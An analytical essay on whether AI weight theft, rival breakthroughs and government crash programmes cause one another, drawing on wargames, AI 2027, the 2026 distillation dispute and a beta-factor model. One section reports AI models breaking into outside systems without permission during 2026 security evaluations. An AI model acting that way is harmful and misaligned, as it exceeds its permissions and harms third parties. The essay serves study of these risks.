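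Many participants wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use whatever access the United States still had. Others suggested an intelligence operation to steal the model. This reverses the usual order and roles, since China makes the breakthrough and the Americans consider stealing it. The exercise did not test whether such an operation would succeed.

Several participants thought they had to use their remaining access to China's networks at once or lose it for good. If China repairs its networks a little more each day, a theft that might be possible this week could be impossible next month. The breakthrough therefore gives the other side both a reason to steal and a deadline, which could make two shocks happen close together. It also makes the theft harder, so a hurried attempt may well fail.

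The players acted on very little information. They did not know how good LING MAO was or how advanced comparable American models were. Knowing more might have made them more cautious or confirmed their fears.

### When players don't know who is responsible

*Robot Insurgency* presents players with a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the four runs, Smith and colleagues found that participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. A group that blames China may want to retaliate, while a group that blames a rogue AI may need China's help, so the same attack can lead to different events next.

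The response to weight theft also depends on knowing who was responsible. A government that knows which state took a model can retaliate against it, as the President does in *AI 2027*. If it knows only that a copy is missing, it has no obvious target, although it might still start a crash programme out of general alarm. The written scenarios avoid most of this difficulty by having the White House identify the thief within days.

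*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The designers scripted the race that follows the first shock, and no player decided to join it, so the exercises don't show that a disaster sets off a race. Designers also scripted the second shock in the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe.

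RAND designed these exercises to find out what governments should prepare. Its after-action reports collect the issues participants raised and the capabilities and plans they wished they had. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 RAND games held between June 2025 and February 2026, with *Cyber Surprise* among the scenarios. Such reports are useful for drawing up a crisis plan but much less useful for judging whether one shock leads to another, because in most of the exercises the shocks arrive on schedule whatever the players do.

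RAND has since started running *Breakwater*, a game that comes closer to the question. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) describes the game's purpose as learning when competitors in an AI race would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, and how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take. If players attack more often when they believe a rival is about to reach AGI, that would be evidence for a link between shocks.

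### Congress against an AI opponent

On 21 July 2026, members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played Washington in an exercise that starts with a rival's arrival, run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*.

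The House Committee on Homeland Security says the exercise is about the consequences of China "obtaining Mythos-level" AI. Mythos is a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, and "obtaining" could mean theft, distillation or China's own research. In the scenario, China surrounds Taiwan with a huge military exercise in the summer of 2027, and American analysts suspect Chinese hackers of attacking the ports, railways and airports that the United States would need to move its forces. The lawmakers have to decide which networks to defend first and whether sending forces would deter China or make things worse.

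The exercise was about surviving a capable opponent, and the players had no chance to prevent the breakthrough. In this scenario, a rival draws level in AI during a dispute over Taiwan, though neither event causes the other. The scenarios about companies tend to leave out this possibility.

### The AI Futures Project's games

The AI Futures Project's exercises, which informed *AI 2027*, have about a dozen players and half-hour rounds. Players decide how to respond to AI progress and to AI systems that may not be trustworthy. The organisers fix the growth of AI capability in advance, and dice determine the AI systems' values.

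The games are therefore a reasonable way to study reactions to rapid progress, but a poor way to test whether a theft or a crash programme would speed that progress up. Kokotajlo, an organiser of the games, has remarked that events like those in the rerun of *AI 2027* are fairly common in them, but this is his impression rather than a count.

### The exercises compared

The table covers the exercises in which at least one of the three shocks occurs. "Injected" includes anything the designers built into the starting position. Where the table lists a proposal as a choice, players only argued for it, because the Day After format stops before anyone carries it out.

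| Exercise | Runs | Shocks injected | Shocks players chose or proposed | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Intelligence Rising* | 43 | Some research breakthroughs; outside start-ups | Theft of weights or secrets; nationalisation and partnerships; races to the highest level of AI | Varies. Theft from the early turns, American partnerships mostly late, several teams often level at the end |
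| *Two Moonshots* | 6 | Chinese crash programme; American company's claim to AGI | Faster American development, which some players opposed | Crash programme, breakthrough, proposed response |
| *Cyber Surprise* | 6 | Chinese breakthrough in cyber AI, then cyberattacks | Theft of the Chinese model, which some players raised | Breakthrough, attacks, proposed theft or sabotage |
| European exercises | 3 | Open-weight competitor equal to the national model | Mainly defensive measures and work with allies | Criminal misuse, then the competitor |
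| CSIS exercise for Congress | 1 | China already has AI at the level of Mythos | Defence of American networks | Breakthrough, then the Taiwan crisis and cyberattacks |

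## The case that each shock causes the next

Shocks may arrive together because each one causes the next. For example, spies steal the leading developer's model, which lets a rival catch up. The leading developer's government becomes alarmed and starts a crash programme, and the rival's government responds with its own.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. GPT-4 was then close to the best model anyone had, and he thought AGI might be three or four years away. His worst fear in *Lock Down the Labs*, the essay on security, is that China will steal a model that can do AI research by itself, just as such models are about to speed up progress enormously. Even if China had been far behind, it could use its copy immediately, and the American lead would vanish. Both countries would then have to race. Neither could spare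 time for safety, because a few months' lead in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might decide a war.

Aschenbrenner discussed the crash programme in another essay, *The Project*. He expected some form of American government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and thought the discovery of Chinese spies in the AI companies was fairly likely to be "a major factor in the ultimate trigger".

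The argument that each shock causes the next depends on four claims: stolen weights speed up the rival's research, news of the theft alarms officials, a smaller lead makes a pause look too risky, and each country's crash programme gives the other a reason for its own. Any one of these could be false even if the others are true.

### What a stolen model is worth

Stolen weights speed up research only if the model is good at research. Aschenbrenner conceded that GPT-4's weights would have done little for China without the recipe behind them. In *AI 2027*, a stolen Agent-1 would speed up Chinese research by about as much as it speeds up OpenBrain's. A thief can't expect a bigger boost than the owner gets, and will get a smaller one if it has fewer chips to run the model on.

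The thief's immediate gain is also limited, because a copy is no better than the original. A rival that trails by seven months and steals the leader's newest model immediately gains seven months at most. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) puts the best American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If the lead is only several months, a theft can't gain China very much. It could gain more if the leader has a much better model in-house, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2.

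After the theft, the gap depends on how fast each side works. If the thief starts level with the leader but works at half the pace, it will be three months behind after six months. *AI 2027* describes a similar case. In August 2027, six months after the theft, DeepCent is working at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power, but is only two months behind.

The missing month probably comes from acceleration. If DeepCent is two months behind, OpenBrain was at DeepCent's present level two months ago. A leader that keeps speeding up made much of its progress recently, so its halfway point is recent too. The table below reconstructs this from the speeds in the story, which are three times the normal rate of progress in January, four times in March, ten times in June and 25 times in August. Speeds for the months in between are rough guesses. Each unit is one month of progress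 without AI help.

| Month of 2027 | OpenBrain's progress in the month | OpenBrain's total since the theft | DeepCent's total at half the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| March | 4 | 7 | 3.5 |
| April | 6 | 13 | 6.5 |
| May | 8 | 21 | 10.5 |
| June | 10 | 31 | 15.5 |
| July | 17 | 48 | 24 |

At the end of July, DeepCent's total is 24. OpenBrain passed 24 roughly 1.7 months earlier, about a third of the way through June. Acceleration alone is enough to shrink a three-month gap to about two. Other events in the story also affect the gap. DeepCent loses time at the start getting Agent-2 to run efficiently, but a spy keeps sending it OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets until August.

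The same figures give a rough estimate of how much the theft helped DeepCent. Suppose DeepCent had not stolen the weights and started February six months behind OpenBrain, which is about 12 units at the speeds OpenBrain had been working at. Suppose also that DeepCent's own models doubled its research speed, as the latest Agent-1 could for OpenBrain. By the end of July, DeepCent would have made 12 units of progress and reached the point where OpenBrain stood at the start of February, so it would still be six months behind.

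Suppose DeepCent steals the weights but has too few chips to get any extra research out of them. It starts level with OpenBrain, makes the same 12 units of progress, and finishes a little over three months behind. With enough chips to work at half OpenBrain's pace, it finishes 1.7 months behind. On these assumptions, the theft saves DeepCent just over four months, and about a third of that depends on having the computing power to use the model. DeepCent is fictional, and a different guess about its speed without the theft would change these figures a good deal.

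Aschenbrenner and Anthropic disagree about how much computing power China would have. Aschenbrenner feared that China could outbuild the United States, in which case a theft that only brought it level might be enough for it to win. Anthropic thinks the American advantage is growing, and cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Anthropic also describes how Chinese companies get round the export controls. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian datacentres. A thief with access to such chips could do more with a stolen model than China's own chip production would suggest.

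### Whether anyone notices

An undetected theft cannot alarm a government directly. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain detects the theft of Agent-2 almost immediately, partly because the scenario's thieves rely more on speed than on stealth. They take about 4% of the model from each of some 25 servers and finish in under two hours. A monitoring system built on Agent-1 spots an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. By then Chinese spies have also been stealing algorithmic secrets for years. Those secrets are much easier to steal than the weights, and their theft is much harder to detect.

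Slow, quiet theft also happens outside fiction. *Lock Down the Labs* quotes the American indictment of a Google engineer who took AI code from the company in 2022 and 2023. He pasted it into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his own account. Aschenbrenner says Google caught him only because he was careless in other ways, such as starting companies in China. Model weights that fill several terabytes are harder to smuggle out than code, but the case shows that a well-defended company can miss a theft for some time.

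If nobody detects the theft, the victim's government may still react when the thief's next model is surprisingly good. That takes longer, because the thief first has to get the stolen model running and then use it for something outsiders can see. Officials would be reacting to a rival breakthrough without knowing its cause, as they do after the second theft in the rerun of *AI 2027*.

A government might also detect a theft and keep it secret. The President could still tighten security and order retaliation, but a crash programme on the scale Aschenbrenner had in mind needs trillions of dollars from Congress. In his account of the trigger, every senator and member of the House forms an opinion about Chinese infiltration, which most of them can't do if only a few cleared officials know about the theft.

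Even a public theft may not change many minds, because many officials already believe in the race. Beall (2025), in written testimony to a House committee, assumed its members were numb to headlines about an AI race with China. He told them there were really two races, one for commercial, military and political advantage and the other for superintelligence. He made this argument without a theft of a leading model's weights to prompt it. In *AI 2027* the theft "heightens" an existing sense of an arms race, which seems about right. A theft would matter more to a government that still doubted the race than to one that had already organised its policy around it.

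### The price of a pause

A six-month pause uses up half of a one-year lead. If the lead is two months, the same pause leaves the former leader four months behind, assuming the rival keeps working at the leader's old pace. This argument is the most convincing part of the causal view, and it requires no unusual assumptions about AI.

Aschenbrenner argues that a developer with a lead of one or two years could spend an extra six months making sure that a superintelligent system was safe, but that a lead of one or two months would leave no room for safety. In *The Project* he imagines officials looking at ambiguous safety results and wondering whether to delay the next training run by three months. Then they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another essay in the series, he argues that every month of lead matters for safety.

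Anthropic makes a similar argument about ordinary competition. If Chinese models are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

The leader acts on its estimate of its lead, which could be wrong. Thieves might end up with a damaged file, or get the whole model but fail to make it run well. The leader may not learn this for months, and until then it would be prudent to assume that the rival has a working copy. A detected theft could therefore discourage a pause within days, even if it never speeds up the rival's research. If a theft goes unnoticed, the leader may still be willing to pause because it thinks its lead is safer than it is.

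It is less clear that the leader would have paused without the theft. The teams in *Intelligence Rising* refused to delay at the end of the game whether or not they had suffered a theft. In Anthropic's more hopeful scenario for 2028, the United States leads by 12 to 24 months and uses that time to set international rules and norms, but American companies are still releasing dramatically better models. A long lead gives the leader time to pause, but a theft that shortens the lead prevents a pause only if the leader would have chosen one.

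### Emergency efforts that answer each other

Aschenbrenner thought that by the time Washington took AGI seriously, the Chinese Communist Party would probably have launched a formidable effort of its own. That would strengthen the American case for a government project, and an American project would presumably strengthen the hawks' case in Beijing. This can happen without any theft. In *AI 2027*, for example, China's crash programme begins before the theft.

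Fear of theft alone can lead to a government project. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who estimated that China could probably still steal AGI weights from a private company that had done everything it could to protect them, if the theft were China's top priority. The expert thought that getting the probability below 10% would more or less require a government project. In this version of the argument, the government starts the crash programme before any theft, to prevent one. A summary that listed a theft, then a breakthrough, then a government takeover would have the order wrong.

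Defensive measures can also provoke the next attack. In *AI 2027*, the White House tightens its chip controls in August 2027 and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees, which exposes China's last spy. China's leaders conclude that the gap will probably grow and that they will have to train their own models from now on. The doves suggest trying to steal the weights again, perhaps by physically getting into a datacentre. The hawks want to act against Taiwan, whose leading chipmaker still supplies more than 80% of American AI chips. The American measures are meant to protect a lead, but they make a second theft and a war look more attractive to China, which has run out of other ways to keep up.

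This cycle depends on what each side believes the other is doing. A secret programme provokes no response until it leaks, and even a false rumour of one may lead a rival to start its own.

Fear could also hold both sides back. Under a proposed system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, each state would threaten to sabotage any project that looked likely to give a rival dominance. If both believed the threat, neither would gain much from racing to superintelligence. Weight theft makes this deterrence harder because a saboteur has to find and disable more than one copy of the model. Sabotage can also fail, as the American cyberattacks on DeepCent do, and leave the two countries closer to war without slowing anyone down. A state facing a rival's crash programme may therefore attack it instead of starting its own.

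### The dispute over Chinese distillation

The 2026 dispute over distillation is a partial test of this argument. American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of American ones. Like weight theft, this is large-scale copying by a rival, and both governments have reacted to it. But the weights aren't taken, so the American developer can still block an account or change the model's answers.

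In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. Anthropic linked more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing. Moonshot then released Kimi K3, which drew attention for its coding ability. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism'*. He alleged that Moonshot had built an internal distillation platform that switched between several routes to the American models to avoid detection.

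The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, then threatened companies that did this with financial sanctions or a place on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts access to American technology. Moonshot replied that Kimi K3's performance came from the company's own changes to the model's architecture. China's commerce ministry promised to take "all necessary measures" against any action that caused substantive harm to Chinese interests.

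On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They said distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy and had significantly shortened the time they needed to build their models.

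Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that by the middle of 2026 Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning. DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million left out the true cost of the data it had obtained this way. The companies hid where their requests came from by using grey-market middlemen known as "transfer stations", and spread the requests over pools of premium accounts. Simple warning signs include an account that runs around the clock.

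This kind of evidence shows that companies took data more clearly than it shows how much the data helped. A company could send millions of requests and still owe most of its progress to its own engineers. According to Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?*, Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, is among those who think distillation may have helped Chinese companies earlier but isn't the main reason for their recent advances. His view carries some weight because the agencies list OpenAI's models among those copied. Some legal specialists also doubt that distillation by itself counts as theft, since a model's output is unlikely to qualify as intellectual property in the way a book does. Complaints about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service are separate and probably easier to make.

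China rejected the advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes the commerce ministry's reply that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation and that Washington was applying a double standard. The reply has some merit. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. But Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K2.5, and most people in the industry accept distillation from open models.

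The dispute has changed American policy only modestly. By May the White House had issued a memo on distillation, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill. The September advisory recommends that AI companies check customers' identities more carefully and send suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them. It doesn't discuss specific sanctions, and when it came out Bessent had not yet imposed the sanctions he had threatened. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies had signed an open letter against sweeping restrictions on distillation. President Trump was planning to discuss AI with Xi Jinping in Washington later in September.

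The accusations produced official alarm and an exchange of threats, as the causal view predicts, but the threats were about trade and neither side answered with a crash programme. Bessent's threat came about five months after Anthropic published its figures, and after Kimi K3 had impressed people. This is one case, and the White House had already taken some interest by then, but the timing suggests that a visibly good Chinese model worries Washington more than evidence of copying does. The theft of frontier weights might well cause a stronger reaction, because no developer could cut off the thief's access afterwards.

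Anthropic has a stake in this, since it says Chinese companies have distilled its models, competes with those companies for customers, and wants Congress to make clear that such distillation is illegal. Its less hopeful scenario for 2028 is still useful as a description of how a rival could draw close without weight theft, a sudden breakthrough or any of the other shocks. In the scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones because of years of distillation, chips rented abroad and weak export controls. American companies face the same pressure to hurry that Aschenbrenner expected from a theft.

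## The case that the shocks share a common cause

A weight theft, a rival breakthrough and a government crash programme can happen together even if none of them causes another. Suppose a company trains a model far better than anything before it. Its weights become a more attractive target for theft, rivals with similar chips and methods may be close to the same result, and officials who had ignored AI ask for briefings. All three shocks become more likely in the same few months.

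### What a jump in capability sets off

In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-2 alarms American officials before it is stolen and also leads China's leaders to order the theft, and neither reaction causes the other.

Anthropic's Mythos model had some of these effects in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by early April the company considered Mythos "capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers" and thought its exposure was growing faster than its defences. In *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, a July podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby credits Mythos with changing the Trump administration's position. He says officials would have found it absurd in March to hold back an American model for safety reasons, but did so in April. His guest Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter *ChinaTalk*,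 estimated that the best Chinese models were five or six months behind the American ones, and that the gap had been nine to twelve months only two months earlier.

A more tempting target for theft, an alarmed government and a rival that was catching up fast all appeared within about four months. These are only conditions for the three shocks. The government, for instance, responded by restraining a model, which is nearly the opposite of starting a crash programme.

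The link to rivals is the least certain. A leap at one company shows others what is possible, but it doesn't give them the means to match it. Schneider thinks that ideas and data tend to even out between the United States and China, while computing power doesn't. By *ChinaTalk*'s count, the rest of the world has ten to twelve times as much computing power as China. Rivals should soon follow a leap that comes from a new idea, but may not if it comes from an enormous datacentre.

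A leap can also prompt the developer to improve its defences. Anthropic put security ahead of its other work, including research, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. A leap therefore makes theft more likely only if the value of the weights rises faster than the defences improve.

Better AI can also make a company with weak security easier to steal from. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian report of a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes repeated staff warnings about OpenAI's security. The company kept much of its code in one shared store, and some research documents were available on platforms such as Slack. These practices became more worrying once AI agents could search large amounts of material quickly. OpenAI says the store does not contain its models'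 weights and that separate systems protect its most sensitive projects.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers have worked on a similar problem for half a century. A power station might have two cooling pumps so that one can take over if the other breaks, but the spare is no help if the same cause breaks both. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists vibration, temperature, miscalibration and bad maintenance among the typical causes. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen trace the first guideline on modelling such failures to an American reactor safety study of 1975.

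The simplest way to estimate the danger is the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failures into two groups. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that strike every component at once, and the rest happen separately. If each of two safeguards fails with probability q, then:

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The term βq is the chance of a common-cause failure. The squared term is the chance that two separate failures happen to coincide.

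If two safeguards each fail with probability 0.01 and their failures are independent (β = 0), both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause (β = 0.1), the common cause makes both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and separate causes do so with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, so a double failure is almost eleven times as likely, although each safeguard is as reliable as before.

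| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that two safeguards both fail | Chance that three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 925 | about 1 in 1,000 |

A third safeguard makes total failure a hundred times less likely if all three are independent, but it adds almost nothing when β is 0.1. Reducing each safeguard's separate failures doesn't help much either. Most of the remaining risk comes from what the safeguards share, so making them less alike would help more.

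The model describes the three shocks themselves poorly. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, it assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs, but a leap in capability only raises the chances of a theft or a crash programme. The components should also be alike, as two pumps are. Engineers usually estimate β from the records of similar equipment, and nobody has such records for weight thefts and crash programmes.

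A common cause is a better explanation where several AI developers depend on the same thing. They may rent computers from the same cloud company, build on the same free software, hire the same outside testers or recruit from one another. Each developer can then look well protected when judged alone, even though a single fault would expose all of them.

### When the adversary can choose

Unlike a pump failure, a spy's attack may be timed to coincide with other failures. Suppose each of two safeguards is down on one random day in a hundred. If they fail independently, both are down on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures also disable the other (β = 0.1), both are down about once every two and a half years. In either case, an intruder who tries on a random day will almost certainly fail. An intruder who can watch both safeguards can wait until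 both are down, so the low probability delays the attack rather than preventing it.

Intelligent attackers also look for weaknesses that developers share, because one way in may then work on several companies. An estimate of β based on past accidents would therefore be too low for such attackers, and it would go out of date as soon as defenders fixed the shared weakness and the attackers looked for another. But a spy who can get into three companies might steal from only one, for fear that a detected theft would close the way into the other two.

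Thieves can also choose when to steal. In *AI 2027*, China may get only one chance to steal a model, so it waits for Agent-2 instead of taking Agent-1. Agent-2 adds 200% to the speed of research, compared with about 50% for Agent-1, so the gain from stealing it is four times as large. Leaving aside China's shortage of chips and the months it loses by waiting, waiting is better as long as the chance of success stays above a quarter of what it was. For example, if China has an 80% chance in 2026, it should wait if it expects more than a 20% chance in 2027.

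A thief who reasons like this will tend to strike soon after a leap, which is also when officials are most likely to be alarmed. Because the thief chooses the timing, the theft is tied more closely to the leap than it would be by temptation alone. The thief would act earlier mainly because of a deadline, such as news that the developer is about to tighten its security.

### The incidents of summer 2026

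Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had got into outside computer systems without permission, mostly during security tests. These incidents offer a way to check whether trouble at several developers can have a shared cause, although none was a weight theft or the work of spies.

The table lists the main cases. Irregular is a company that tests models' hacking ability for several developers. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets.

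| Developer and system affected | When it happened | When it became public | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July | None |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 30 July | Irregular |
| OpenAI: a website | Reportedly May | 4 August | Irregular |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: outside internet services | Tests began 25 July | 4 August | UK AI Security Institute |
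| Meta: a third-party service | Reportedly May | By 6 August | Irregular |
| Google: three companies | May | 18 September | Irregular |
| OpenAI: an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | About 24 September | None reported |
| OpenAI: US government websites | Not stated | Late September | None reported |

Some of the dates are uncertain. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) puts all the Irregular cases in May, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates Anthropic's earliest ones to April. The dates of the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's August technical report. The two cases at the bottom of the table, which have no evaluator, come from ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

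The disclosures clustered, and to a large extent each one led to the next. OpenAI announced its incident on 21 July in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026). This prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests two days later. Anthropic found its three incidents on 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI about a related case, which OpenAI made public in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026). Meta had disclosed its own case by 6 August, according to *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026). Google confirmed its incidents only in September, after a newspaper asked about them.

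The incidents in Irregular's tests can't have caused one another in this way. Anthropic and Irregular did not notice the April breach until July, so it cannot have led to Google's in May. At least six of the eight cases in the table happened before 21 July, and no developer had disclosed any of them by then. A count by announcement date would therefore show a quiet spring followed by nine weeks of frequent incidents.

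It is harder to tell whether the incidents themselves clustered, because the companies began looking hard for them only in July. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Many were not yet public. Most were not known to have caused harm, and some came from tests meant to provoke bad behaviour. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even rare misbehaviour produces many incidents. Eight published cases are far too few and too selective to show when the incidents were most frequent.

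### One supplier or better models

Half the cases in the table involve Irregular. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all its customers' later disclosures to the "same underlying issue" that Anthropic had made public on 30 July. A test environment had internet access by mistake, and a made-up company in one test scenario had the same name as a real website. Constantin points out that this greatly changes how the incidents should be interpreted. We would learn a lot about the models if four developers had lost control of them independently, but a single faulty test environment is more informative about how the developers manage a supplier.

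Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios. All three involved unintended internet access. According to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), the computer scientist Alan Woodward accused Irregular of using ambiguous language to make several breaches sound like one. Irregular has an obvious interest in a low count, but its explanation still fits the main fact that four competing companies had very similar accidents while using the same tester.

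The shared fault stayed in place for some time, and models occasionally acted on it. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic found them in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. A common cause can therefore produce events weeks apart, rather than striking everyone at once as the beta-factor model assumes.

The cases that did not involve Irregular need another explanation. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed test environment, but the UK AI Security Institute had given the models internet access on purpose. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against treating the Hugging Face and Irregular cases as the same, because their technical failures differed.

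Better models are the most plausible link between all the shocks. OpenAI blames the incidents involving its two outside testers on the test arrangements combined with the models' growing abilities. Irregular says that the real website was easy for most frontier models to break into and that such skills are now common. Two years earlier, a model with the same accidental connection would probably have done much less with it. Four companies had nearly the same accident because of the supplier, and the models' greater capability helps explain why it happened in 2026.

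OpenAI appears in five of the eight rows, which may also reflect weaknesses at the company rather than a common cause. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The lawsuit alleges at least 80 other cyber incidents involving its agents, according to *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026). *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports a spokesperson's reply that the lawsuit singled OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That is an argument for a common cause, but OpenAI has an interest in making it as the defendant. A long list of incidents at one company could mean that its controls were worse, or only that it and its critics searched more thoroughly.

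### How to recognise a common cause

If shocks share a cause, removing one leaves the others as likely as before. By this test, the Irregular incidents had a common cause. If Anthropic had never run its tests in April, Google's models would still have encountered the same fault in May. The disclosures fail the test, because without OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, Anthropic would not have begun its review when it did.

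The same test works in principle for thefts and crash programmes. Suppose AI capability leaps in half of all years. In those years, the chance of a theft is 35% and the chance of a crash programme is 50%. In other years, the chances are 5% and 10%. Within each kind of year, the two events are independent. Averaged over all years, the chance of a theft is 20% and the chance of a crash programme is 30%.

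A theft and a crash programme both happen in 17.5% of the years with a leap and 0.5% of the others, or 9% of years overall. If the two were independent, the figure would be 6%. Crash programmes occur in 30% of years, and preventing every theft would not change that. But they occur in 45% of the years with a theft, so a historian who didn't know about the leaps might well mistakenly conclude that thefts cause them.

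Preventing a theft is different from observing that none took place. In a year without a theft, the chance of a crash programme is only about 26%, because such a year probably had no leap either. If thefts caused the extra crash programmes, preventing all thefts would lower the rate to that 26%. The two explanations fit the same records and their predictions differ by only four percentage points, so telling them apart by counting would take hundreds of years of observations.

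The details of individual cases would be more useful. If a theft failed by luck, because a spy fell ill or a file was damaged, researchers could check whether the government went ahead with its programme anyway. The dates on official papers would also help. If ministers approved a crash programme before they heard about a theft, the theft did not cause it, even if they announced the programme soon after hearing the news.

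## The case that authors and game designers produce the sequence

Thefts, breakthroughs and crash programmes may keep appearing together because writers and game designers put them together. A sceptic can argue that *AI 2027* and the tabletop exercises are therefore no evidence for or against a connection between the real events, since people would have written and played much the same sequence in either case. The argument draws on psychology, the rules of the games, and the small circle of people involved.

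### Why a causal story seems likely

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran at a forecasting congress in July 1982. The subjects were 115 professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Neither group saw the other's question.

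An invasion and a suspension in 1983 cannot be more probable together than a suspension with or without an invasion, because every case with both events includes a suspension. Both groups gave low estimates, but the group that read about the invasion gave higher ones. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this error the conjunction fallacy. They describe the rule it breaks, that two events together can't be more probable than either one alone, as perhaps the simplest law of probability.

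Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people often judge probability by how typical an event seems or how easily it comes to mind, and that a specific case can be easier to imagine than the broader category it belongs to. It is hard to picture two superpowers breaking off relations for no stated reason, but the break seems natural if it follows an invasion of Poland.

The same thing happens when people bet money. In another of their experiments, someone repeatedly rolled a die with more green faces than red, and people won $25 if the sequence of colours they had chosen came up. One sequence was identical to another except for an extra green at the start. The longer sequence could never come up without the shorter one, so the shorter one was the better bet. Most people chose the longer one, because the extra green made it look more like what such a die would produce.

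A scenario about AI works in a similar way. Someone asked whether the United States will start a crash programme in 2028 has to think of a reason why it would. A story in which spies steal a model and a rival then draws level gives them two reasons. Each added step makes the story easier to believe, even though it makes the whole sequence less probable.

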